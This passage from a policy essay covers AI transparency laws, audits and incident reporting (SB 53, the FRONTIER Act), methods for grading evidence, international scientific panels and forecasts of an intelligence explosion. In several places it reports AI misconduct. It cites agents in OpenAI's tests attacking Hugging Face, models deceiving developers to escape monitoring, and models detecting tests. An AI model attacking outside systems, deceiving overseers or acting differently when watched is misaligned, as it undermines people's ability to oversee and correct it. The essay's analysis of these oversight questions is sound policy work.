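Companies often reply that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues think the industry discloses so little that it could reveal much more with almost no harm. Publishing what competitors already know does little commercial damage. Developers can share sensitive details only with the government, and can report a flaw to the people able to fix it before making it public.

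Many current whistleblower protections cover only employees who report lawbreaking. But a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without breaking any law, so the academics suggest protecting good-faith reports of danger more broadly. They also favour compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a narrow definition of an incident, because too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones.

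On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) judges that the act largely adopts the report's recommendations. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions are these:

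- Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.
- They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
- Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.
- Employees who report dangers have legal protection.
- The Attorney General can seek penalties, which Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts at up to $1 million per violation.

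These are almost entirely process rules. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so even someone who still holds the central rule could accept most of it. The duty to assess internal use is an important addition because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and a law that applied only to released products would not have covered them.

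California ignored some of the report's advice. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against both choices, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm whose models matter a great deal. But the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this, two of the tests the report proposed.

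The law's effect on public knowledge is less clear. Anyone can read the frameworks that large developers publish, but California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. Journalists therefore can't get these reports through records requests, and researchers can't study them for patterns.

Confidentiality can encourage people to disclose more. The US aviation system that collects confidential safety reports depends on pilots and others being willing to admit mistakes, and a company may tell an official things it would never publish. But confidential reports are useful only if the officials who receive them have time to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents would cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think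 the benefits probably exceed that, but a state emergency office has a far smaller budget. It could help outsiders at little cost by publishing anonymous summaries.

### Audits in Illinois and Congress

New York has passed a transparency law similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later proposals would have outsiders check what companies report. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, published in June 2026, reports that Illinois had just passed SB 315, under which auditors examine whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such an audit can show that a company broke its commitments, but a company that commits to little can easily pass.

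The same article describes a draft federal bill that addresses this weakness, the Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the bill, licensed auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and recommend changes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

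On 23 July 2026 the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were good enough.

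The bill defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This standard is sensible in principle, but it would require auditors to estimate the probability of unprecedented disasters, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do reliably enough for policy. Two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

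The bill has some protection against lenient auditors. It would bar the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit. A licensed organisation would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organisation a reason to be strict even when its client would prefer leniency.

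The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. The government could drop older models from the law as computing gets cheaper, but if better algorithms made a smaller model dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is substantive regulation that would heavily constrain the company, but it would apply only after evidence of danger appeared, much like an if-then commitment. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in a House committee in early September.

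### Whether companies' own reports are enough

All these laws depend heavily on what companies choose to report, and the EU's experience shows how that can go wrong. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The institute does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. It thinks uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may partly explain the lack of reporting, and it recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

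The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident would help. It includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have counted. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reactions to the Hugging Face attack suggest that a company and its critics could argue for months about whether that condition was met. It would be safer to require companies to report the deception before that argument is settled.

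SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company expects a 25 percent chance of being caught hiding an incident, the expected fine is $250,000, so hiding it is profitable whenever disclosure would lose the company more than that in business. This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation if the truth came out, which could be much larger than the fine. Still, a fine that grew with revenue would better deter the companies with the most to hide.

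Even honest companies under-report when they do not look for problems or do not recognise them. No reporting law could have made OpenAI disclose the warning signs it failed to understand before the Hugging Face attack. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance in medicine can be low even where the law requires reports of adverse reactions. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers supply the information only they have, while whistleblowers and outside researchers make it harder to leave things out.

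Government testing could provide another check, if the testers have enough time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. A government could then weaken the safeguard without changing the law, by hiring too few testers.

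### When reporting replaces action

Some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues take this concern seriously, but reply that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and campaigners put pressure on companies, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they learn. SB 53 only partly provides for public disclosure, because many of its reports are confidential, and it contains no general plan for responding to alarming reports.

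The history of seat belts shows how slowly governments can act on what is known. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in all new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from the car industry. Bommasani and colleagues tell this story in the California report and conclude that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

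The value of evidence depends on whether anybody will act on it. In the earlier example of a $30 billion rule, the study was worth $19.5 billion on average, assuming the legislature would adopt the rule if the risk proved real. If the chance of adoption were only 50 percent, the study would be worth half as much. If the legislature would never act, the study would be worth nothing, at least as a guide to legislation.

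The main problem with combining reporting duties and a ban on state laws is that states may be unable to act on the evidence reported. The Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. If auditors had found a serious danger in the first year, California could not have responded with a stricter law on how companies develop their models. Only Congress could have, and Transformer observes that attempts to regulate frontier safety at the federal level had so far produced "no wins". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Supporters could reasonably argue that one national system of audits is better than fifty different ones, and that building it early is worth a concession.

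## Who judges what the evidence shows

A legislature that is free to act on a report of danger still has to decide whether to believe it. The Science paper divides that judgement into certifying evidence, which means deciding whether a finding is credible, and synthesising it, which means weighing findings that may conflict. The academics think the procedures for both are immature in AI.

Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect in their laboratory trial. Someone has to assess the quality of each study and explain what the two results mean together. AI has no standard procedure for doing this, as medicine does.

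### How medicine grades evidence

Health organisations in many countries use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. For each outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a stroke, reviewers gather the studies and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

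- risk of bias: the researchers made mistakes in designing or running the studies;
- inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness: the people, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question;
- imprecision: the range of plausible effects is wide;
- publication bias: studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

They can also raise the rating of observational studies, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

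Hong and colleagues assigned their participants at random, so their trial would start with a rating of high. The wide range of their estimate would lower that by one level for imprecision. As evidence about a real attack with today's models, the trial would drop at least one more level for indirectness, to low or very low. On the narrower question of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners with the trial's tasks, the rating could stay at moderate.

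The five checks work well for AI, and publication bias deserves extra attention because companies hold most of the test results. The starting points are a poor fit, because nobody can run a trial of loss of control or study past catastrophes. A careful laboratory experiment, a threat model and a casual guess would therefore all be rated very low. Reviewers would need finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale, for instance between a behaviour that several teams have reproduced and one that a single company has reported.

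GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, which depends on costs, harms and patients' values too. Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation. But even when the evidence is weak, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment if patients would probably die without it, or strongly recommend against one that offers a modest benefit and might do catastrophic harm. The 2024 statement's central rule makes no exception for such cases.

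### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to a common procedure for judging evidence. It does not require peer review, but selects sources by judgement, looking for originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This suits a field where important results often appear first in company reports. However, readers cannot see how a particular source scored, as they could under GRADE, and impact is a doubtful sign of credibility, since a weak study can attract a lot of attention.

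Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. An advisory panel then comments on the draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists China among them but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

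That edition covers less than the first, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It adds forecasts and four scenarios for progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The Science paper, which drew on the first edition, grouped hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together, but the evidence on the three has since diverged.

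| Risk | What the 2026 edition reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software | How many attacks AI has caused, and whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners; one model beat 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures | How far the need for materials and practical skill still stops people |
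| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas, and more of them can tell a test from real use | Whether tests would reveal a dangerous ability before release |

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition is narrower than many people's and would exclude the Hugging Face incident.

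The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not have included that incident anyway. It mentions a laboratory trial, apparently the one by Hong and colleagues, that was part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum and whose results were not yet available. A lawmaker who relied on the report in the autumn of 2026 would have missed both the incident and the trial's results.

### The United Nations panel

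The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel's 40 members come from every region of the world, serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said governments face "rapidly changing, often conflicting sources of evidence", which are hard to synthesize.

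The panel covers much more than the Safety Report does, including health, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety. It warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel's finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That is true, but a lawmaker cannot tell from it how likely a violation is or how much harm it would do.

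Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Its work may matter most to countries without their own experts, since it finds that most countries, including rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models on their own.

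The panel and the Safety Report both warn that evidence arrives too slowly. Bengio helps lead both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani wrote *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* alone, before the UN panel existed. He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and wants it to remain a synthesis, but he thinks experts still lack a way to form a consensus, by which he means general agreement that builds as rigorous evidence accumulates. He thinks NeurIPS could provide it because of its reputation and size (more than 16,000 people attended in 2024).

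He proposes three low-cost experiments. A permanent working group would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that try to build agreement, for instance by surveying experts or analysing conflicting results. The conference would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the event.

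The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees. The authors try to agree by discussing the evidence, without voting. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to probabilities, such as "very likely" for at least 90 percent, and can set out the competing interpretations. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

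Bommasani suggests starting with which tests of AI models to trust and which thresholds should decide whom a law covers. Both are sensible choices. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to use tests "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which tests those are.

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. A more serious objection is that companies have great influence there. Their employees attend in large numbers, some hold leadership positions, and the conference depends heavily on industry money. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this influence much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers.

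That comparison is not convincing, because a reviewer from Google can step aside from one paper, but a threshold affects every large developer, and excluding all their employees would remove many of the people who know the models best. Publishing everyone's interests and reporting the answers of academics and company researchers separately would be more practical. NeurIPS also has too few virologists to certify claims about biological weapons, so it would need partners.

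### What people cite to US agencies

Regulators also receive evidence directly from anyone who writes to them. A US agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages.

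They used a language model to extract the citations, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites (including news and social media). They then compared each group of commenters with businesses, adjusting for the length of the comments. The table gives each group's number of citations as a multiple of the business rate. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from that rate.

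| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | (1.6) | (1.2) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | (2.8) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | (1.1) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues find little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which some scholars fear. They add that citing so little "conflicts deeply" with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. This criticism is slightly overstated, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and the websites it cites may contain technical reports.

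About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when commenters cited them. The share did not differ clearly between groups. An agency that accepted only peer-reviewed research would have to ignore about two-fifths of the research cited to it.

More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55 percent of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 percent for universities.

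The study takes its title from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguishes honest brokers, experts who widen the choice of policies, from issue advocates, who narrow it. Tran and colleagues count civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of source. But the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, and a campaigner can cite laws, studies and news stories that all favour the same policy. The researchers also could not tell whether the citations influenced any agency.

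### Disagreement about the future

Experts also disagree about what will happen next, so better procedures for judging evidence would not settle every dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Dawn Song, who helped lead the 2024 statement.

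A summary that the research institute GovAI published under the same title on 28 September 2026 argues that years of progress could take months or less. It cites Anthropic's report that in August its systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

Much depends on r, the returns to research effort. It can be understood as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research, because the same computers can run more AI researchers. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency then takes

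2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer and progress slows down. If r is 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time, and if r is 1.9, 28 percent less. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 20 doublings in the first of these accelerating cases and after about seven in the second.

董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese summary of the paper, reports central estimates of r of about 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. According to the paper's calculations, if AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

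The estimates of r describe past research, done mostly by people. Nobody yet knows whether returns would stay as high if AI did all the work with a limited supply of chips. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the authors name hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as possible obstacles. Two experts can therefore accept all the data and still disagree about what will happen. Narayanan signed the 2024 statement alongside Song, but his argument against basing policy on forecasts of unprecedented events applies to this forecast too.

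Lawmakers can adopt some of the paper's proposals without settling the dispute. Companies would have to report how much of their research they have automated and how fast their models are improving, and auditors would work inside the companies. These measures would cost relatively little and would help show who is right. The paper also suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. This would be very costly if the forecast were wrong, so lawmakers would need much stronger evidence to adopt it.

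### Waiting for consensus

A lawmaker who waited for every expert to agree could wait a long time. If 95 percent of experts accept a finding, a randomly chosen panel of 40, the size of the UN's, has only a 13 percent chance of containing no dissenter. Requiring unanimity would therefore block most findings that nearly all experts accept, and an industry that wanted delay would need only one sympathetic expert on the panel.

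The IPCC can report dissent, but to reach agreement, its authors often focus on expected outcomes they can quantify and may play down extreme ones, another criticism Bommasani acknowledges. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A similar process for AI could therefore give lawmakers the least help with the risks SB 1047 was meant to address.

Bommasani answers that experts who disagree can still agree on what they do not know and how to find out. His example is marginal risk, which experts broadly accept as the way to assess open models, although they disagree about how large it is. Neither he nor the Science paper tells lawmakers to wait for a consensus before acting.

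Mapping disagreement is most useful when it identifies a measurement that would change people's minds. In the dispute over an intelligence explosion, one such measurement is whether progress speeds up as companies automate more of their research. Reporting only that experts disagree is much less helpful, and people who want delay can quote it. Even with a good map of the disagreement, officials must still decide how much of it to accept before they act, by weighing the harm of an unnecessary law against the harm of a late one.
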